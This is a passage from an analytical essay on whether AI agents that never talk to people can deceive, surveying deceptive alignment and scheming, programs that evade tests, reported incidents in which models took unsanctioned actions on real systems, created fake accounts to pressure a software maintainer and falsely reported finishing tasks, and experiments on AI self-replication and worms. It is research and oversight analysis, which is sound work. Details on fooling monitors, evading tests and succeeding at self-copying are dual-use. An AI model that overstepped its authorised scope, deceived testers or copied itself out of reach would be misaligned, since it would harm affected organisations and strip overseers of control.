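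If the agent deletes the whole log, the owner can see that something is missing, so the agent has only concealed what it did. If it deletes only the line that records a login, the log still looks complete, and the owner will probably conclude that nobody logged in. But the agent has deceived no one if nobody reads the log and no program checks it.

An agent might also interfere with whatever does the checking. Some philosophers say that deception has to work through evidence, so a surgeon who made a patient believe in vampires by operating on his brain would not have deceived him. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes a similar case in software. Researchers were using an evolutionary method to repair faulty software, and a scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files,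 and the scoring program then gave every candidate perfect marks. The candidate had broken the scoring program rather than deceived it, but the marks were misleading evidence for anyone who trusted them.

A real incident from 2026 is harder to classify. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

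Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of behaviour. The tip fits one of them, in which a model submits a sensitive form on a real website when it should not. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for this one, although the police had good reason to object. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

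The form was a statement to people, even without a conversation, so the model was not a no-dialogue agent while submitting it, just as an agent is not one while emailing a stranger. But it is doubtful that the tip was a lie. To lie, the model would have had to believe that it knew nothing about the murder and intend the police to think that it did, but it may just have been completing an exercise it had set itself. The tip was not deception either, because it misled nobody, and one false tip is not a systematic pattern. If it had reached the detectives, though, they might have wasted time on it whatever the model believed.

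### Programs that behave differently when tested

A program can also mislead people by doing one thing during a test and another afterwards. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution properly only while the test lasted. The software made no statement to the regulators, but they drew a false conclusion from an accurate measurement. In this case, people at the company intended to mislead them.

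An AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use without any intent to deceive. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later filed the Philadelphia tip. In tests with far-fetched scenarios of blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it was not confident that they represented what the model would do in real situations of that kind.

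This is a good reason to doubt the tests, but it isn't evidence that the model deceived anyone. An office worker who recognises a fire drill and walks out calmly has not deceived the fire warden, even if she would panic in a real fire. On the signalling account, the model's good behaviour in tests would be deceptive only if it persisted because it misled the testers. That could happen if a company kept retraining a model until it passed, and the training taught the model to recognise tests instead of changing how it behaved elsewhere.

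### Ofria's digital organisms

Something like this has happened to programs much simpler than a language model. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand stories from researchers who work on digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves with random changes and compete for resources such as processor time. One story comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who was studying how such programs cope with a high mutation rate. In his system, a program that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed.

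Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Ofria expected this to stop copying speeds from rising. They stayed constant at first, but then began to rise again.

He eventually found the cause. The test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs appeared not to copy, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

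Ofria first responded by giving the test environment random inputs drawn from the same distribution as those in the main environment, so the programs could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because some programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy faster than its parent.

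Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent as the programs ran, instead of relying on how a program behaved in a separate test. He removed any program that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors.

None of these programs had a mind or knew it was being tested. Random changes made some of them stop copying on the test's inputs. The system deleted fast copiers that lacked this trait, while those that had it survived and passed it on. This is an anecdote, with no figures for how many programs there were or how long they took to evolve. Ofria also built the copying, the mutation and the test into his system, so the story shows that a test can produce programs that defeat it, but not how often this happens with AI models.

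Who was deceived depends on the definition of deception. Under the traditional definition, nobody was, because the programs intended nothing. Park and colleagues include the case in their survey as an example of cheating a safety test. It fits their definition best if the victim is Ofria, who for a while wrongly believed that his test was limiting how fast the programs copied themselves. On the signalling account, the test itself can be the receiver, since it responded to the programs' behaviour and produced the wrong result.

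### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 20 out of 100 programs are fast copiers, and that a test removes every program it catches copying fast. If the test catches all 20, the 80 programs that pass include no fast copiers, so a pass means there is no risk of fast copying.

Now suppose that 18 of the 20 fast copiers stay still during the test. The test catches the other 2, and 98 programs pass. About 18% of those are fast copiers, compared with 20% before the test, so passing barely lowers the chance that a program is a fast copier. An observer who sees only the pass rate will see 98% instead of 80%, and may well conclude that the programs have become safer.

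When one of the 18 passes, a tester who trusts the test completely will lower her estimate of the chance that it is a fast copier from 20% to zero, so the result has clearly misled her. A tester who knows that 18 of the 20 stay still will lower her estimate only to about 18%, which is still slightly further from the truth. If all 20 stayed still, every program would pass, and a tester who knew this would leave her estimate at 20%. The result would not mislead her, but the test would give her no protection because it would not catch any fast copiers.

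Ofria's two problems were different partly because repeating the test would help with only one of them. In the same example, if each of the 20 fast copiers has a 50% chance of passing, about 10 of the 90 programs that pass will be fast copiers. Running the test five times would let through fewer than one on average, if the runs are independent, because a program would have to be lucky every time. But repetition would not catch the 18 that stay still whenever they receive the test's inputs.

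### What counts as an audience

Ofria's programs had a kind of audience even when nobody was watching, because the system measured their behaviour and deleted some of them as a result. Here, an agent's audience is any person or instrument whose reading of the agent's behaviour determines what happens to it. This includes an administrator who checks logins and can close an account, and software that disconnects a machine when its traffic looks unusual. It does not include a log that nothing reads, or a passer-by who notices a busy data centre and walks on.

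An audience in this sense is different from an addressee. A tip was addressed to the Philadelphia police, but their interpretation of it did not determine what happened to the model. Ofria's programs addressed nobody, yet their survival depended on a measurement. An agent on the internet that never talks to people might have many such audiences without exchanging a message with any of them.

An agent is deceptive only if its audience misreads its behaviour and this misreading helps explain why the agent behaves that way. Most programs that security software scans have an audience in the scanner but aren't deceptive, because they are exactly what they appear to be.

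### Whether "deception" is the right word

Many philosophers would say that this stretches the word too far, because they define deception as intentional. They use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. On their view, a program that stops copying when it receives certain numbers is no more deceptive than a white wall that looks red under a red lamp. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that accounts based on function, and Skyrms's in particular, classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

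The objection is right that the word "deception" has misleading associations. Park and colleagues list Ofria's programs alongside CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy and arranged a false alliance with one player after agreeing with another to betray it. CICERO exchanged messages with people and made plans that depended on their replies. Ofria's programs did neither, and a reader who sees both listed under "deception" could easily think the programs were more cunning than they were. But the comparison with the white wall goes too far the other way. The programs stayed still during the test because programs that did so had survived, and nothing similar explains why the wall looks red.

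If we call it "test-dependent behaviour" instead, 18 of the 98 programs that pass are still fast copiers. The test still caused the problem by removing the fast copiers it detected and leaving the ones it missed. A tester would have the same reasons to vary the test and to keep measuring programs after they had passed.

Deception of this kind gives us no reason to expect a plan. A fraudster who learns that his bank has introduced a new check can work out a way round it before he meets it. Ofria's programs could not do this. When he changed the inputs, they had no way round the new test until random changes produced one. A language-model agent might be able to plan ahead as the fraudster does, if it can read a description of the check. Keeping the details secret could therefore help against such an agent, but it would have made no difference to Ofria's programs, which adapted to his test without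 any description of it.

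## Whether the danger depends on deception

Much of the writing on AI risk centers on deception because of how companies develop AI systems. They train a model, test it and then decide whether to release it. If a company finds that the model has unwanted goals, it can retrain the model or choose not to release it. A model with such goals would therefore have to appear well behaved to be released. An agent that is already running on the internet outside anyone's control seems to have no such need for deception.

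### Deceptive alignment and scheming

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how training could produce a deceptive model. Training rewards a model for pursuing one objective, but the model may come to pursue a different one that earns similar rewards. If it infers that poor results lead to changes in its weights, it may pursue the rewarded objective only to protect its own. They call this deceptive alignment and think it requires three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, or it would have no reason to protect that objective. The model must represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something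 it does itself.

Their example is a robot on a small grid. The trainers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five runs, and the trainers can change its goal only after the first or second run. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave its goal alone, and it can go to B on the other three. A robot that couldn't tell which run it was on might still choose B at random half the time, which would get it there slightly more than once on average, a little better than choosing B every time.

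Hubinger and colleagues call the switch to the model's own objective "defection", and expect a model to defect whenever it believes that doing so will no longer get it modified. The model might also plan around its programmers, because they could shut it down or decide not to deploy it. On this account, the model deceives first and does most of the harm after it has stopped pretending.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It also has to care about consequences beyond the period that training pushes it to optimise for, and conclude that performing well will help it or other AIs gain power. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model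 trained with the standard methods of 2023, though he said he was "just pulling a number from my gut". Two of his reasons for doubt are that training might keep changing a schemer's goals however well it performs, so pretending would not protect them, and that the extra planning might make it perform worse.

Carlsmith finds schemers especially frightening because they would try hardest to stop people from discovering their goals, and might undermine safety work on later systems. But he thinks other kinds of model can also be dangerous. For example, a model that seeks only a high score on its current task might try to escape to get that score.

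### An argument that a silent agent is safe

A sceptic could use the usual account of deception to argue that a no-dialogue agent poses no danger:

1. AI systems deceive people to get permission or to avoid correction.
2. A no-dialogue agent that is free on the internet already has permission, and nobody corrects it.
3. So it has nobody to deceive.
4. So it is not dangerous.

The first step is a fair summary of deceptive alignment, although AI systems also deceive for other reasons, such as winning a war game. The second step is true only of the agent's operators. They may have released it and stopped watching, but they can't give it permission to use other people's computers.

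The agent therefore probably does have someone to deceive. It may last longer if the people who can delete it, block its traffic or close an account it uses misread what it is doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of its tests in 10 of 122 runs, and attributed most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

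Mythos 5 could talk to people at that point. Its operators had already given it internet access, but it still needed someone else's approval. If a silent agent needed to mislead an administrator, it could rename a file or alter a log instead.

Some agents may have nobody to deceive, for example because nobody is able to remove them, but that would not make them safe. It would make them harmless only if harm required deception, and the argument includes no reason to think it does. The Morris worm crashed Princeton's computer by overloading it, regardless of what anyone there believed. Similarly, a speeding driver on a road with no police has nobody to hide from, but he could still hit a child who steps out in front of him.

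An agent with harmful goals may even be more dangerous if it has no need to deceive anyone. A deceptively aligned model pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can eventually be free from correction. An agent that starts out free from correction is already in the position such a model reaches after defecting, and it has never had a reason to behave well.

### Four imagined agents

Suppose an agent floods a hospital's network with traffic and makes no attempt to hide. The staff notice within minutes but can't stop it, and patients miss their treatment even though nobody has been deceived. A perfect lie detector would not help against such an agent, though whether one could exist depends on how hard its copies are to remove.

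Suppose an agent deletes duplicate files to free up space. It does this flawlessly in tests, and its developers approve it. It then reaches a clinic where two patients with the same name have similar records, and it deletes one of the records. The agent never tried to look safer than it was. It behaved as it had in the tests, but the tests did not include records that only looked like duplicates. A wider range of tests could have prevented the harm.

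Deception matters much more for an agent that runs on a university's computers, where an administrator could delete it in a minute. It lasts only because it has given itself the name of a routine program. At £50 of electricity and computing time a day, it costs the university £50 if someone spots it on the first day and £18,250 if nobody does for a year, so almost all of the harm depends on the disguise.

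The last agent wanted to spread, and behaved well in training until the company released it. It now copies itself openly. Anyone who studied only its present behaviour would find no deception, but it had to deceive its developers to be released. There is some evidence that models hide things before release, but it falls well short of this case. In a risk assessment, Anthropic reports "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of a model, along with a willingness to misbehave to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic does not think this implies a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions. Covering up a shortcut on a hard task also requires much less planning than behaving well throughout training to win release.

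### What Anthropic's audits missed

The file-deleting agent roughly resembles the Claude models that broke into real organisations during security tests. In its September 2026 assessment of those incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

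Anthropic's researchers read what the models had written while working, inserted questions at various points in the old runs, and reran parts of those runs with altered evidence. They were most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package while repeatedly writing that the internet was simulated. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but tended not to during the task.

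Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers to an inserted question acknowledged that it might affect real systems. That share had fallen close to zero by the time it published.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers it said its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said it was authorised to access the company's system. It usually assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

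Most of this looks like poor judgement rather than deception. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic later built simulated exercises with the features its audits had lacked, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. If the model had been hiding this tendency from its testers, it would probably have tried to hide it there too. This suggests that the earlier tests missed the tendency because they lacked those features. The 82% is not an estimate of how often the model would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it, and the model was right whenever it concluded that the exercise was fake.

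Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was not fully candid. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

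On the signalling account, biased reasoning would be deceptive if it had survived training because it misled whoever was checking. Anthropic's classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes at an early stage and 2.0% at a late one, so training does not seem to have favoured it. But these mild forms may not be closely related to what happened in the incident.

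An ordinary product decision probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on a few sets of tasks that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it only for accepting that a task was impossible. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake.

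The September assessment did not cover the tests at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs there. The fake accounts were plainly a means of deceiving people, so it would be wrong to conclude from the September findings that Mythos 5 does not deceive. But the model's use of them on a software maintainer does not show that it had deceived the people who audited it before release.

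### What silence takes away and what it adds

An agent that never talks to people can't pressure a maintainer through fake accounts or recruit people to help it. In the malicious package incident, Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number that a human helper could have given it in a minute. The lack of a helper delayed the model but did not stop it, because it needed the number only to register an email address and eventually found a free email provider it could use instead.

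An agent that never talks to people also can't be misused through chat, since nobody can ask it for help with a scam letter or a poison. Somebody could still start it with a harmful instruction and leave it running unattended. If nothing enforces the silence, an agent that can send email may start doing so when it runs into an obstacle.

A silent agent can't ask what an unclear instruction means. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope for the exercise, and the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without hearing from a person. When researchers later asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had. No person was taking part in the run to ask it that question at the time.

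A silent agent may also have no way to hand back a task that has gone wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to end the exercise seven more times, and during the same run it also broke into another organisation's machine.

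Anthropic tested the effect of giving a different model a working way to end its task after its target had shut down partway through. Researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task in every rerun that started when it found its target was gone, and in 40% of reruns that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet around it was real. A program could accept the model's command to end the task without any person reading it, so an agent that never talks to people could have this safeguard too.

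Human correction is harder to replace. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a long run therefore seems a poor substitute for a person who keeps watching.

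Written notices can prevent some unauthorized access. In reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model accessed the real company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the model received a more forceful note from its operator. Website owners could post similar notices for a silent agent to read, although an agent with harmful goals might well ignore them.

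### Whether an untrustworthy agent's reports are worth having

A silent agent also gives people no statements to check. A sceptic could reply that this matters little because an untrustworthy agent's reports are of little use anyway, and there is good evidence for this. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

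Järviniemi and colleagues found a wider gap between what models say and what they do. They took the summary Mythos 5 was using to track its work in the AISI incident, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly showed a gap.

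An agent's own account of its actions can even make monitoring worse. Anthropic ran a monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, including the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

But in another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not noticed it and written about it, because the actions alone did not look suspicious enough. Nobody can know in advance which kind of agent they are dealing with, so it seems best to have both the agent's account and a record of its actions, and to examine them separately. Even an account that may be false is useful, because any mismatch with the record shows investigators where to look. Järviniemi and colleagues discovered that Mythos 5's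 answers were unreliable by comparing them with what it did, and they could not have made that comparison with a model that answered no questions.

A monitor can also read the reasoning of an agent that never talks to anybody, if the agent runs where its developers can see it. The developers would probably lose this access if the agent moved to a stranger's machine.

The sceptic's reply also applies only to what an agent tells people, not to what they tell it. A correction can work even if the agent is dishonest, as long as the agent acts on it. A schemer might obey only while it thought someone was checking. Mythos 5 did usually follow a direct order in the AISI simulation. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, on top of the 16 pieces of information, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

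## What copying itself requires, and which AI systems can do it

An operator can stop most AI agents by ending the program that runs them, even if the agents would disobey an order to stop. This no longer works once an agent has a working copy on a machine the operator doesn't control. Several research groups have tested whether AI systems can make such copies, but they counted different things as a copy.

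### What counts as a copy

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai say an AI system self-replicates only if it creates "a running, separated copy of itself" on another device without human help and the copy can do what the original can.

These conditions exclude weights saved on a memory stick, because nothing is running, and a copy that fails when somebody switches off the original, because it isn't separate. They also exclude cases where an engineer has to repair the installation halfway through, because the system has had help. Finally, they exclude a copy that lacks some of the original's abilities, because it may be unable to copy itself again, in which case the process ends.

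Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models because a copy has to be separate from the original. An agent built on a company's closed model can copy its harness, but both the original and the copy stop if the company shuts the model down.

Copying only the harness and instructions could still cause trouble. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 forum post, discusses agents like OpenClaw, in which a small set of text files defines the agent and an open-source program passes its requests to a language model. Such an agent can spread by copying only those files, which is far easier than getting a leading model's weights off its developer's servers. But it relies more on outside resources, such as an account with whoever runs the model. The post doesn't present these agents as a likely threat to human existence, but it compares their potential harm to that of computer viruses.

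It is debatable whether an agent of this kind self-replicates. The copy keeps running if somebody deletes the original's files, but both stop if the company that runs the model cuts off access. Under the Fudan definition, the copy isn't separate enough to count as self-replication. That seems right when the question is whether anyone can still switch the agent off, because the company can.

An agent may also install a model other than its own. This isn't self-replication either. The difference matters because the new agent has the abilities of the installed model, which may be much weaker than the model that installed it. An agent might instead train a new model to succeed it, but none of the experiments below tested that.

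### Five stages

An agent that copies its own weights has to complete five steps. It has to gain access to another machine, which it might rent or break into, transfer the weights to that machine, and start inference there. It then has to keep the copy running, and the copy has to be able to repeat the process.

How hard each stage is depends on the model. A closed model would have to take its weights from its developer, whereas an agent running on an open-weight model can download them from a public website. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, most agents copied the weights from the machine they were on, but a few found the model on Hugging Face and downloaded it, although nobody had suggested this.

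Starting inference on the new machine causes many of the failures. The machine may have too little memory, the wrong version of some program, or a processor that the software doesn't support. A conventional worm avoids these problems because it is small and needs very little from the machine it infects.

### Early tests in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers four abilities: obtaining model weights, installing a copy on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. The institute divided these into 20 families of tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud computing company, and simulated outside services where it could. Of the seven leading models it tested, the best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9 families.

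The scores overstate how reliably the models succeed, because they count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would solve a task by that standard about half the time. An agent might well get ten attempts at renting a server, but perhaps only one at stealing weights from a company before somebody notices.

The models were good at buying computing time and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a task that required forged identity documents, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or to get model weights past realistic defences. AISI expected models to do better on the identity task soon, because image generators had advanced since the tests.

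The institute tested the abilities separately, so a model that passed every test may still be unable to do the tasks in sequence. A failure is more informative, because a model that can't do one of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate. But low scores may partly reflect unwillingness, since some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

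Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence by putting 32 models into the same harness and asking each resulting system to replicate itself, without telling it how. Each system had ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the new model and its harness were both running and answering requests. By this measure, 11 of the 32 systems could self-replicate. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. In several runs, the system also did things nobody had asked for, such as shutting down other programs that were in its way.

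This finding contradicted OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own, higher-ranked models on parts of the task and concluded that the risk was minimal. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of the disagreement. The Fudan harness made the model write down what it understood, what it lacked and its next three steps before acting. The two companies had published too little about their harnesses to allow a comparison.

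Each system had only ten attempts, though. A 14-billion-parameter model's 10% success rate comes from a single success, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A system with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been capable of copying themselves.

The evidence that larger models are better at copying themselves is also weaker than it looks. Pan and colleagues say that success rises from 10% to 70% as models grow from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. But all the 123-billion-parameter models they tested came from Mistral, while the two models with about 14 billion parameters came from other companies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from other differences between companies' models. According to Air and colleagues, the Fudan experiment also found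 a 70% success rate for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

The setting was also easy. The system already had access to the target, a virtual machine the researchers had prepared on their own server. It had to log in and install some missing software, but it didn't have to find the machine or break into it. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary open-weight models could install themselves in early 2025, but it has little bearing on whether they could have spread.

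### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step of breaking into another machine. Each run used two containers (sealed-off environments on one server that behave much like separate computers) connected by an isolated network. The agent started in one container, and the other ran a web application with a single planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a password, take control of the second container and install a working model there. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new model answered requests, whether or not it could then attack anything itself.

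| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 | 19% | 7% |
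| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The highest figure, 81%, is the easiest to misread, because Claude Opus 4.6 copied Qwen's weights rather than its own, which were on Anthropic's servers. The researchers had put Qwen's weights on the starting machine. Any copies that tried to continue would have had Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded on the same target in only 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up, and the 81% figure is reasonable evidence for that.

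Almost all of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was in moving and running the weights, because the older model could already break into these simple targets easily. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies.

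The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved the state of containers in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, and started new runs from there against different targets. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% at the second hop and 6% at the third. Multiplying these by the first-hop rate gives about a 0.1% chance of a chain of three copies with one attempt at each hop.

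The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. The researchers started it once, on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Every hop met the Fudan definition, since each copy ran its own weights and continued without help. But one chain can't establish how often the model would succeed. If it succeeded at each hop as often as it did in the main experiment, it would finish a three-hop chain about 4% of the time.

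The targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each application stored a password for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that have suitable processors and that current open-weight models can break into.

### A worm that chooses its targets

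In a June 2026 experiment, Guan and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow released a worm that had to look for targets on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network imitated a company's mix of servers, office computers and smaller devices. The worm ran on an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

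The worm also attacked three more machines, whose flaws became public only after its model's training ended. The researchers gave it published information about these flaws while it ran, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. So the model could exploit flaws it hadn't learned about in training if it could read about them.

Individual attempts failed often, because an attempt had to pass several stages. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, an AI newsletter, takes the success rates as about 80% for finding the flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for starting a copy. Multiplying them gives:

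0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

An attempt therefore produces a copy about 37% of the time, even though two of the three stages usually succeed. A fourth stage with an 80% success rate would lower this to 30%.

Multiplying is correct only if each rate leaves out attempts that failed at an earlier stage. The 88% clearly does, but the exploitation rate is less clear. Guan and colleagues give 44% "over all attempts", and 52% to 55% when every machine counts equally, however often the worm attacked it. If the 44% includes attempts that never found the flaw, the calculation is 0.44 × 0.88, or about 39%. The two answers are close enough that the choice hardly matters here.

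Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Three independent attempts with a 37% chance each would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. The worm could retry for a week but reached only 62% of the machines, so its attempts were evidently not independent, and on some machines every copy that tried failed.

The 88% is partly due to tools that the researchers wrote. The model kept making errors when setting up its own software on a new machine, so the researchers' tools package the worm, install what it needs and launch it. The model then had to deal only with whatever went wrong. The result is just as worrying if the concern is a person who builds a worm on purpose, since that person could write such tools too. But it is weaker evidence about what an agent with only a general-purpose harness could do.

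Most of the copies would also fail the Fudan test. Only five of the 33 machines had the kind of processor the model needs, so a copy on any other machine had to use a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, even those five didn't run the model, because the researchers had too few processors and served every copy from a shared pool. They tested installing the model separately, on machines with their own processors. The worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts.

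Every machine in the experiment had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or anyone monitoring them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation". That is fair, because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide.

### Anthropic's television boxes

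All of these experiments needed at least one powerful processor. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. Their study consists of several separate tests, which news reports have tended to conflate.

The first was about hardware. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for $55 apiece. They wanted to run a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 13 gigabytes, too much for any one box, so they split it up. Each box computed two of the model's layers and passed its result along the local network.

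The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The researchers set this up themselves, so the test shows that such devices can run a fairly capable model, but it doesn't show whether an AI could have done the setup.

They also estimated what a large number of boxes could do. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, had more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly boxes like these and cheap routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, although the speed measured on the 15 boxes would imply about 52,000. Just 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor, can match even the higher figure, and renting them costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote. Because the boxes provide so little computing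 power for their number, their attraction for a replicating agent would be that nobody is in charge of all of them.

The second test was whether a model could start inference on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to install Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion, on nine types of machine, including a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a gaming computer. It read the error messages, wrote its own installation scripts and succeeded on eight of the nine. Here too, the model installed a different model, not a copy of itself. The result is still impressive, because Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, usually failed at this stage in the Palisade experiment. It transferred the weights in 32 runs but produced a working copy in only 6.

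In the study, the success rate for installation also rose from 45% to as much as 84% when one generation passed its record of errors and fixes to the next. The weights stayed the same, but later copies didn't have to solve the same problems again.

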